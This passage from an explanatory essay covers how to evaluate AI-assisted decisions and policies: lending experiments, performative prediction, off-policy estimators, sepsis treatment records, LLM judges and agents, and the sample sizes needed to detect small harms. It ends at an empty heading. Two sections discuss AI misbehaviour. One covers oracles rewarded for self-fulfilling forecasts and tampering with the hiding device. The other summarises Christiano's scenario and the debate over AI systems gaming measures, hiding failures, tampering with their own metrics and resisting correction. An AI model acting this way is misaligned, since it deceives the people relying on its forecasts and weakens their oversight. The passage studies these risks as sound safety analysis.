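Sometimes a bank only needs to know which of two procedures makes fewer mistakes, which is easier than finding out how many mistakes each one makes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising which cases come with an AI recommendation while a human makes every final decision.

Here is the argument in lending terms. A mistake is either a loan that defaults or a refusal of someone who would have repaid. Let $R$ be the number of people per 1,000 who would repay if they all received loans. The number of mistaken refusals is $R$ minus the number of approved borrowers who repaid, which gives

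$$\text{mistakes} = R - (\text{approved and repaid}) + (\text{approved and defaulted})$$

$R$ is unknown, but if the bank randomises which files come with a recommendation, $R$ is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when the bank subtracts one group's total from the other's.

Suppose officers working alone approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay and 60 default, while officers who see the recommendation approve 650, of whom 590 repay and 60 default. The recommendation prevents 50 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, but the total number of mistakes remains very uncertain. $R$, the number of applicants per 1,000 who would repay if approved, is at least 590, because that many repaid when officers saw the recommendation, and at most 940, because 60 defaulted. Officers working alone may therefore make anywhere from 110 to 460 mistakes per 1,000. $R$ also cancels out of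 the comparison if the bank counts a default as four times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The comparison requires that the recommendation affect borrowers only through the officer's decision, so the bank couldn't, for example, show it to applicants.

### Predictions that change what they predict

All of these calculations assume that an applicant's chance of repaying doesn't depend on the bank's forecast, but it often does. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely.

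Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this effect its name in machine learning and a mathematical treatment. A model with parameters $\theta$, once in use, produces a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the model. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on a case $z$. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

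In words, it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, the share of borrowers who default is 5% plus half of whatever the bank forecasts. If the bank forecasts 5%, 7.5% default. If it then retrains and forecasts 7.5%, 8.75% default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10%, where the forecast matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges like this if the error function is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In this example, raising the forecast by one percentage point must raise the default rate by less than one point.

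A stable forecast can still be bad for everyone. If the default rate were 5% plus 0.95 times the forecast, the only stable forecast would be 100%. Each round of retraining would fit the latest data better, until the bank's forecast was perfectly accurate and every borrower defaulted. If the bank had forecast 0%, only 5% would have defaulted, but once it has settled on 100%, it has no current data showing that.

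If an AI forecaster can work out what its forecasts cause, rewarding it for accuracy would reward it for choosing forecasts that bring themselves about. Hubinger and colleagues hope for predictors that make each prediction separately, without trying to make later ones easier. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted a training setup that removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which he wrote with Xavier O'Rorke, describes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that only answers questions and is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

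The procedure works as follows. The oracle writes its forecast, and a random device then decides whether to hide it. If the device hides the forecast, nobody sees it until the outcome is in, and the oracle's reward depends on how close the forecast came. If people do read the forecast, the reward is a fixed amount whatever happens. So the oracle's reward is

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{hidden}] \times S(\text{forecast}, \text{outcome})$$

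where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the forecaster reports its true belief. A forecast that frightens people into proving it right earns nothing extra, because it can frighten them only when no score is at stake. The oracle does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Predicting what will happen if no one sees the prediction is ideal for some purposes, such as early warning of an epidemic. It is less useful to a bank that intends to read the prediction and use it to set the interest rate.

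The design also yields little data. If the bank asks for 10,000 forecasts a year and hides 1% of them, it gets 100 scored results a year, each three years late. Hiding more gives the oracle more to learn from but leaves the officers to decide more loans unaided. The oracle must be unable to tamper with the device, and hidden answers must stay hidden, or the oracle will again have an incentive to influence people. The method suits forecasts much better than advice. If the bank asks for a better lending policy and nobody reads the answer, nobody tries the policy and there is no result to score.

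## Estimating an untried policy from logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data produced by another. A bank can sometimes use it to evaluate a new lending policy without trying it. If the old policy occasionally made the decisions the new one would make, the bank can use the results of those decisions to estimate the rest. This is useful when a trial would be expensive or dangerous. A website can compare ways of choosing advertisements without experimenting on its visitors, and a hospital can compare treatment rules without changing anyone's treatment.

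### Four ways to use the log

Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under an old policy to estimate the value of a new one, meaning the average result it would get. Record $i$ contains a situation $x_i$, the action $a_i$ taken in it, the result $r_i$ and, ideally, the propensity $p_i$, which is the probability with which the old policy chose that action. The new policy would choose action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi(a|x)$. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) compares the main estimators for single decisions.

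The direct method fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the result of each action, and averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

This estimate is unbiased (right on average over many logs of the same kind) if the model's predictions are right for the new policy's actions. But the model learned mostly from the actions the old policy took most often, so it may be least accurate where the two policies differ.

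Inverse propensity weighting uses the real results and gives more weight to those the old policy was unlikely to produce:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{p_i}$$

If the old policy took an action one time in ten and the new policy would always take it, each result of that action counts ten times. Write $p(a|x)$ for the old policy's probability of action $a$ and $r(x,a)$ for the average result. The old policy's probabilities then cancel:

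$$\sum_a p(a|x)\,\frac{\pi(a|x)}{p(a|x)}\,r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,r(x,a)$$

The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Dudík and colleagues point out that a company running a website often knows its own past policy well, so correct propensities are easier to get than a correct reward model. The drawback is high variance, because a few results with large weights can dominate the estimate.

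The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights, rather than by the number of logged decisions, makes the estimate a weighted average of observed results, so it can't fall outside their range as a plain weighted estimate can. It also usually varies less than the plain estimate. It is slightly biased on a small log, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

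The doubly robust estimator begins with the direct method's prediction and uses the weighted results to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The weight multiplies only the prediction's error, so large weights have little effect when the reward model is good. Dudík and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are right, provided the bank fits the reward model on separate data.

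### A lending example

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank's old policy approved a random 90% of group A, and those loans earned an average of 6 each. It approved a random 10% of group B, and those loans earned 1 each. The bank wants to know how much it would earn per applicant if it approved everyone.

The average over the 1,000 approved loans is 5.5, which is far too high because 900 of them came from group A. Weighting fixes this. Each group A loan counts $1/0.9$ times and each group B loan counts 10 times, which gives

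$$\frac{900 \times 6/0.9 + 100 \times 1/0.1}{2000} = 3.5$$

That is the correct answer, since half the applicants would earn 6 and half would earn 1.

The bank pays for the correction in precision. A common rule of thumb says that a weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{2000^2}{900\,(1/0.9)^2 + 100 \times 10^2} = 360$$

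results. The 1,000 loans carry the information of about 360, because 100 of them have to represent half the applicants. A more modest proposal loses much less. If the new policy approved all of group A and a random 20% of group B, the same 1,000 loans would be worth about 950.

The next table shows what the four estimators return when something goes wrong. The true value is 3.5 in every row.

| What the bank gets wrong | Direct method | Propensity weighting | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
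|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The reward model predicts 3 for group B, not 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The log gives group B's propensity as 20%, not 10% | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4.33 | 3.5 |
| Both of these mistakes | 4.5 | 3.25 | 4.33 | 4.0 |
| The old policy never approved group B, and the model predicts 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

When the reward model and the recorded propensities are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is wrong too, but the two errors multiply. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's error and $\varrho$ the true propensity divided by the recorded one. The estimate is off by the average of $\Delta(1-\varrho)$ over the new policy's actions. For group B in the fourth row, $\Delta = 2$ and $\varrho = 0.5$, so the estimate is off by 1 for half the applicants, or 0.5 overall. If both errors are small, their product is very small.

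The last row is the dangerous one. The log contains no information about the reward group B would receive, so it cannot support an estimate, yet every formula still returns a number. Propensity weighting leaves group B out of the sum, which in effect assumes that its reward would be zero. The self-normalised form treats group B as if it were group A, and the other two use the reward model's guess.

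### How the estimates fail

The overlap condition fails in that last row because the old policy gave group B no chance of approval. Fixed rules often violate this condition. For example, a bank that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 has no overlap for approvals below that score. It can create overlap by approving a random 1% of those applicants, but each of those loans would then have a weight of 100 in an estimate for approving them all.

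Unrecorded reasons for past choices also make the method fail, as the officers' phone calls did in the previous section. If officers had used such calls to choose the 100 borrowers in group B, and the other 900 would have lost the bank 2 each, approving everyone would earn 2.15 per applicant, but all four estimators would still return 3.5. An automated system that makes its own decisions and records its propensities avoids this problem because nothing outside the log influences its choices, whereas we can rarely be sure of that with records of human decisions.

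Weights also multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a case involves $T$ decisions and the result comes only at the end, the weight for the whole case is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|x_t)}{p(a_t|x_t)}$$

Suppose the bank used to decide by coin toss each month whether to send a borrower a reminder, and it now wants to know what would happen if it always sent one. Over 30 months, about one borrower in a billion would have received every reminder, and the estimate would weight that borrower's result about a billion times. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. If borrowers make monthly payments, the bank can weight each payment using only the decisions made up to that month, which keeps the early weights small. This doesn't help if the only result is repayment or default at the end.

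Searching for the best policy is harder than evaluating one. Suppose the bank tests 100 candidate policies that are all really worth 3.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will average about 4.25. A learning algorithm that compares a very large number of policies will tend to pick those whose values are most overestimated, and these often take actions that are rare in the log.

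### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a natural case for this kind of estimate. Doctors in intensive care repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Nobody wants to test an unproven policy on patients that sick, but hospitals have detailed records of what doctors did. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, learned a treatment policy from such records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, say it showed how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations from intensive care data. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a paper on whether clinicians accept such recommendations, cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut deaths from around 13% to around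 5%.

That figure is a projection. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with the AI Clinician paper, explains why such projections are fragile. Gottesman and colleagues trained their own policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients, so their results don't measure the AI Clinician itself, but the problem was much the same. Every four hours, each policy chose one of 25 treatments, which combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

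Early versions of the policy recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no records of similar patients left untreated, the algorithm estimated that a treatment doctors rarely tried might be better than the ones with known bad results. This is the same overlap failure as in the lending example, but a hospital that followed these recommendations could kill patients.

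Patients had an average of 13 decisions each. For a policy that always makes a single definite choice, plain weighting gives a patient weight only if the doctors made the same choice as the policy every time. By a rough calculation, if the doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 1,060 of the 19,275 patients would match on all 13 decisions. If they agreed half the time, about two would. Distinguishing a death rate of 5% from one of 13% with any confidence would take roughly 70 matching patients, even ignoring the further loss from unequal weights. The log can therefore help evaluate a policy that mostly copies the doctors, but it is of very little use for one that often departs from them.

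Gottesman and colleagues split their data at random 50 times into training and test sets and applied several estimators. Survival was worth 100 and death −100, discounted for time, so a policy's value had to lie between those numbers. The unweighted estimators' results varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. The estimate from simulating patients with a learned model was far steadier but too optimistic. It valued the learned policy at about 70, although the doctors' own policy was worth about 30 and even a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 50 with the usual length of stay.

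The self-normalised versions gave more believable estimates. A self-normalised doubly robust estimator rated the learned policy above the doctors', with a fairly tight spread. It also gave similar middle values to random treatment and to no treatment, though with much wider spreads. Because it barely distinguished no treatment from the doctors' care, its results aren't strong evidence. The learned policy's apparent lead disappeared under a self-normalised estimator that used no model of the patients, which suggests that some of the lead came from the model overestimating the policy's value.

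The learned policy also depended on how patients' conditions were summarised. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The four new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Gottesman and colleagues also stress that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every reason behind a doctor's choice, so someone who knows the disease has to judge that.

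The AI Clinician's large predicted reduction in deaths was estimated from records of doctors who often chose differently, so it should be tested in a trial before anyone relies on it. This doesn't show that the AI Clinician's recommendations were bad.

### When the action is a piece of writing

A lender has two main actions and the sepsis policy had 25, but a recommendation system may have a million. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) finds that reward models must then extrapolate to actions that rarely appear in the log, while the propensities become so small that the weights are unstable. Aouali also argues that with this many actions, optimising the estimate becomes a bigger problem than making it accurate. In his experiments, with up to a million actions, objectives that were easier to optimise did better than more sophisticated estimators.

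For a language model, the action can be an entire reply, and the number of possible replies is practically unlimited. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a new model gives each token of an old 200-token reply 5% less probability than the old model did. The weight on that reply is then $0.95^{200}$, or about one in 28,500. Something like the curse of horizon can therefore occur even when a single reply is the only decision.

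*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how this affects the doubly robust estimator. Most weights are near zero, so the correction nearly vanishes and the estimate inherits any bias in the reward model. Occasionally a huge weight distorts the estimate. Many companies also sell access to a model without revealing its token probabilities, so nobody outside the company can compute the weights.

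One response is to evaluate a smaller decision. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a chatbot that gave advice based on data from people's wearable devices. They kept the language model fixed and evaluated only two choices at each turn: which tool to use, if any (a web search, a program or an email), and whether to answer briefly or in detail. These choices have eight combinations, few enough for the log to cover. The old system hadn't recorded its propensities, so they estimated them from the log and capped every weight at 50 to limit the influence of rare choices.

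The log came from seven students, who rated 280 replies from one to five stars. A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. These are averages, and results differed widely between users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool scored worse both on ratings and on an objective score that mostly reflected whether the tools worked.

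The finding about subgroups is a useful warning, but the evidence for it is weak. With seven people in four subgroups, at least one subgroup had no more than one member. The ranges around the two totals overlap, and when Ozolcer and Bae estimated the two components separately, the policy with the highest total scored below the no-tool policy on both. The total can rank policies differently from its components because it used different weights for different users, so the result is sensitive to the choice of weights. Nobody then tried the policies to check the estimates. The reward was based on satisfaction and whether the tools worked. The study didn't measure whether anyone became healthier, which would only become apparent much later.

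Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, also shrink the set of actions, but they learn the categories from the data. Their system, PolicyLift, learns to sort logged texts into a few types that predict the result and that the old system used in a wide range of situations, then learns which type suits which situation. To write a new text, it generates drafts with the old system until one is of the chosen type. If a bank's old system wrote a firm reminder one time in ten, PolicyLift would need ten drafts on average to get one.

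PolicyLift takes the final text from the old system's drafts of the chosen type, so the estimated value of choosing the type is also the value of sending the text. This also means PolicyLift can never write anything the old system wouldn't have written. On a public benchmark of personalised film descriptions, it raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Those rewards came from a simulator trained on real users' responses, so the result shows that the method can find what the simulator rewards, but not that people would have liked the texts more.

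### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers often use one language model to judge another's replies because human ratings are slow and expensive. The judge can make systematic errors, which developers can correct with a small set of human ratings. But those ratings are usually of an older model's replies, which differ from the new model's.

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, starts with $n$ replies from the old model that people have rated and $N$ replies from the new model that they haven't. Let $g^*(z)$ be the human rating of a reply $z$ and $\hat g(z)$ the judge's. The estimate is

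$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g^*(z_i) - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

where the $\tilde z_j$ are the new model's replies. This has the same shape as the doubly robust estimator, but the weights don't come from probabilities. A separate program converts every reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The weights $w_i$ are those that make the old replies, taken together, resemble the new ones as closely as possible. "Closely" here means the least total distance one would have to move the old replies to turn them into the new ones, a quantity from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport. An old reply that resembles many new ones gets a large weight, and its error counts for more in the correction.

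Xiang and colleagues tested this on collections in which people had chosen the better of two replies, estimating the share of comparisons a model won. For GPT-4, the estimate was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for an ordinary doubly robust estimate and 15.3 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model used as a judge on its own. The improvement was less certain on the other collection, where the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 12.5 points to 10.3 but varied between repetitions by more than that difference.

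These are real human verdicts, which makes this the best-grounded of the recent results on language models' replies. But a preference between two replies is still an opinion about the text, formed before anyone has acted on it. The method also assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on similar replies, which could fail where a small change in wording reverses the meaning. "Take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol" may well be close together in a space of meanings, but a judge that misses the difference would make very different errors on them. The method handles only single replies, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations for future work.

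### When users choose which model to use

Many services let users pick a model, and users' reasons for choosing go unrecorded, like the ones that misled the bank. A person who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and then rate it highly. The log would make that model look better for users in general than it is.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, exploit a difference between language models and loans. A developer can rerun another model on a saved prompt and see what it would have written, so the missing text is easy to get. What the developer can't rerun is the user's reaction. They combine the replayed texts with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The experiment supplies an unbiased estimate $r^*(x,m)$ of how people rate a text $m$ written in response to prompt $x$. The value of using model $a$ on that prompt is then

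$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big]$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of texts that model produces when the developer reruns it. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the replayed texts and the experiment are enough. The large log of users' own choices isn't needed to make the comparison valid, though it can make the estimate more precise.

The proof requires that a user's hidden tastes affect the text only through the prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a single question and answer but not for a long conversation, where every user reply depends on what the user is like. The proof also requires that the experiment cover the same kinds of prompt and text as the estimate.

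To see how much the log helps, they took 48 news articles with summaries from 20 models and simulated both the users' choices and the experiment. They measured how much worse the recommended model was than the best one, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss. With 2,000 biased ratings from the log and 20 randomised ratings from the experiment, a method that combined the two had a loss of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings and no logged ones, the loss was 0.0121, slightly lower than the combined method's.

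But using the log alone came second of six methods by average rank, which suggests the simulated bias wasn't severe enough to do much harm. Language models rated the summaries on accuracy, coverage, clarity and brevity, and each user was a different weighting of those scores. So the experiment tests how to combine data under known rules, and Jin and Syrgkanis say it doesn't test the theorem directly. A companion experiment on software repairs uses a firmer result, whether the repaired program passes its tests, along with measures of the repair's size and focus.

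### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent that browses websites or runs programs combines both difficulties, since it takes many steps and each one is a piece of text. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights for agents on four common benchmarks spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. No practical log is long enough to average out a spread that large.

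Their alternative, ADWM, is a world model, a program that imitates the environment. It learns from logged episodes to predict what an agent will see after a given action. To evaluate a new agent, the world model and the agent take turns producing observations and actions until the episode ends. Another part of the system predicts the reward at each step, and the estimate is the average total reward over many simulated episodes. This extends the direct method to sequences and has the same weakness. If the simulation is slightly wrong at one step, the next step starts from the wrong place.

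ADWM also steers its predictions towards observations that would make the new agent's later actions more probable. This is odd for a simulated environment, because the next page on a real shopping site depends on what the agent clicked, not on how well the agent will cope with that page. The argument for steering is mostly empirical. In a single-run test on a simulated shopping task, the agreement between estimated and true rankings fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it.

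That agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Across six comparisons, ADWM scored between 0.67 and 0.90, averaging 0.82. Plain propensity weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15, even though Liu, Xiong and colleagues gave both the old agent's token probabilities, which a real evaluator would often lack. Self-normalised propensity weighting averaged 0.48 and matched or beat ADWM in three of the six comparisons. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attributed its successes to ties that arose when weights became too small for the computer to represent.

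The true values came from running the agents on the benchmarks, so the estimates were compared with real task results rather than a judge's opinion of them. But five of the six comparisons were easy tests, because each ranked only five policies, all made from one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. Anyone who knew those percentages could probably have guessed the order without a world model. In one of the five, the plausible range for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. The sixth comparison mixed two different agents and gave a more convincing correlation of 0.81 over ten policies. Even with a correct ranking, someone deciding whether to release the best agent would still not know whether it succeeds 30% or 90% of the time.

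### Long-run results from a short trial

All of these methods need a log of decisions whose results are already known. A bank with a completely new policy may have no such log, but it may be able to run the policy for a few months. It would then have early payment records under the new policy, and both early payment records and final results under the old one.

*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) combines old records with a short trial of the new policy to evaluate policies that make a series of decisions, such as a course of medical treatment. The records show how early measurements relate to the long-term result, and the trial shows what early measurements the new policy produces. The paper has two estimators, one that uses a weighted regression and one that is doubly robust. It warns against judging by the early measurements alone, since an aggressive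 cancer treatment can bring a good early response and worse health later.

*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024), by Yuta Saito and co-authors, covers cases where short-run measures don't capture all of an action's long-run effect. It splits the long-run result into a part that those measures explain and a part that depends on the action itself. Using the short-run measures reduces noise in the estimate, and the second part accounts for effects that bypass them. Estimating the second part still requires overlap, because only the old records contain long-run results.

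The approach in *Softer Surrogates* requires that, once the early measurements are known, the long-run result doesn't depend on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the bank's new policy approves the same people as the old one but refuses payment holidays in month 20. A six-month trial would show identical payments under both policies, so their estimated long-run results would be the same, whatever happened to the borrowers who later needed a holiday.

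## Effects too small or too widely spread to measure

Off-policy evaluation reuses results that the log already contains. It can't help with diffuse effects, which no single record shows.

Suppose an AI assistant with 100 million users causes each user to spend one minute less with friends each week. Together they would lose about 1.7 million hours of company every week. No user would notice, because the time a person spends with friends varies by hours from week to week for other reasons. A rare harm can go unnoticed too. If the assistant raised the share of users who become depressed in a year from 5% to 5.1%, it would cause 100,000 extra cases. None of the 5.1 million depressed users could tell whether the assistant had caused their depression, since nearly all would have become depressed anyway.

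### How many people a test needs

The usual way to find such an effect is to give the assistant to a random group of people, withhold it from another group, and compare the averages. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared*, gave a rule of thumb for the size of each group:

$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance between people and $d$ is the difference the test should detect. With groups of this size, a test with a 5% false positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$, which is called its statistical power.

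The 16 comes from the uncertainty in comparing two averages. The difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$, and a measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about two standard errors. Chance can push the measured difference below the true one, so the true difference has to be about 2.84 standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Setting $d = 2.84\sqrt{2s^2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives roughly $16s^2/d^2$.

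Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes 1,600 people per group, an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000, and an effect of 0.001 takes 16 million. If the time people spend with friends has a standard deviation of five hours a week, detecting the lost minute would take 1.44 million people per group. Detecting the rise in depression would take about 770,000.

Even very large companies can have too few users in an experiment to measure its effect. *SQR* (2018), a paper on experiments at LinkedIn, reports that the site had millions of visitors a day but that 60% of its experiments affected fewer than 10% of active users. Measures such as revenue also varied so much that small tests were inconclusive.

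Training a model on a small or widely spread effect is harder than detecting it, because the developer has to learn which of the model's behaviors caused the effect. Each behavior accounts for only part of it. If ten behaviors contribute equally, detecting one behavior's share takes a hundred times as many people as detecting the combined effect.

### What advertisers cannot find out

Advertising is a good test of how much this matters because the conditions for measurement are unusually favourable. Online advertisers can randomly choose who sees an ad, and many of the resulting purchases come within weeks. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on advertising. The median campaign ran for two weeks and reached over a million people.

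A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer kept about half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Customers spent $7 on average over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The 35-cent increase is about 0.005 standard deviations, and by Lehr's rule, detecting it takes about 735,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect the 25% return 74% of the time.

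In nine of the 25 advertising experiments, a campaign that exactly paid for itself would more likely than not have appeared to do nothing. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. The median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as much data to detect that smaller difference. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily take more than 10 million person-weeks.

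Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't is cheaper but much less reliable. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser aimed it at people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect.

Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts on advertising, as one might expect if firms learn very little from the results. These findings may not apply to small firms or new products, and sales are an unusually erratic measure. Well-being survey scores don't have such extremes, so a chatbot's effect on them might be easier to detect. But collecting those scores requires asking people how they are, while shops record sales automatically.

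### When no untreated group remains

Lehr's rule assumes there is no interference, meaning that treating one person doesn't change another person's result. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half use an AI assistant to write their applications. If 60 of the assisted applicants and 40 of the others get jobs, the assistant appears to raise a person's chance from 8% to 12%. If all 1,000 used it, there would still be 100 jobs and the average chance would be 10%. Interference can also hide harm. If an assistant's users stop asking their friends for help, the friends lose company too, and a comparison between users and friends would understate the harm.

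A company that releases a model to everyone on the same day has no comparison group. It can compare the months before and after, but elections, holidays and competitors' products also affect those months. People who choose not to use AI are a poor comparison group because they differ from users in other ways. AI also affects them, since they compete with users for jobs and read text that users' assistants write. Anderson and colleagues observe that companies look at collective effects such as polarisation or job losses only afterwards, if at all.

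Randomising by town, so that everyone in some towns can use the assistant and nobody in the others can, captures most of the effects that users have on their neighbours. The sample is then much smaller, because each town counts as one case. Rearranged, the rule of thumb gives the smallest detectable difference as $d = 4s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between towns and $n$ is the number of towns in each group. With 20 towns in each group, that is about nine-tenths of the standard deviation, and surveying more people in each town helps very little. The bank could test its lending policy this way, but it would detect only a large change in household debt. Effects that cross town boundaries, such as changes in national politics, reach both groups, so the comparison does not show them.

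A company can also stagger the release, adding a random tenth of the towns each month and comparing them with the towns still waiting. Everyone gets the product eventually. The company can detect effects that appear within a few months this way, though early results can mislead, and on some platforms an effect has reversed over time. After the last towns join, there is no comparison group left, so a harm that takes two years to develop would appear in every town at nearly the same time. The company could hold a few towns back for longer to check for slower effects, but their residents might start using a competitor's assistant.

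### Trial and error favours what people can measure

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) considers what could happen to a society if AI improves mainly at what people can measure. In the opening example of Part I, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep what works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't be done by trial and error, because no quick test shows whether her election would lead to the society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two abilities, since it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for any goal with a quick, measurable result.

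Christiano applies the argument to institutions. Police would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Companies would increase profits by manipulating customers. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, choosing measures would also become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would leave it to systems that learn by trial and error. He thinks human control over the future would fade gradually, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time.

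Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, objected that Part I doesn't explain why people couldn't reverse the decline. He argued that, because Part I doesn't involve AI causing human extinction, it describes an existential catastrophe only if the decline is permanent. He suggested that competition would discourage anyone from giving up the systems, companies profiting from them would lobby against restrictions, and people would honestly disagree about whether life was getting worse. Those pressures would delay a correction, which could become impossible if society grew dependent on the systems or the systems themselves resisted change.

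As an example of competition, Clarke described a police chief who keeps using a biased crime-prediction program because dropping it would raise the recorded crime rate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people might on reflection still prefer a biased program to human bias if the program meant less crime and lower costs. Clarke accepted this, but added that using such a program might entrench it and set a precedent. They also disagreed about whether people would catch an AI system that tampered with its own measurements. Shah thought AI systems were easier to inspect than human brains. Another commenter, Ofer, answered that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor chose a front-page story than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post.

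Other critics thought the story was too mild. Donald Hobson argued that a system optimising a simple measure hard enough would eventually leave no room for people, though he conceded that decades of gradual decline might come first. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, expected competition to favour general systems that plan far ahead, and thought these systems would turn to extremely malicious strategies.

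The essay's starting point is easy to accept, since the advertisers Lewis and Rao studied could hardly measure profit, and clicks have become a popular substitute. Its forecast is much less certain because it depends on people losing the ability to improve their measures, which nobody has tested. Researchers can measure some hard-to-measure things if they spend enough money, and several groups have tried to do this for the effect of chatbots on loneliness.

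### Randomised trials of chatbot use

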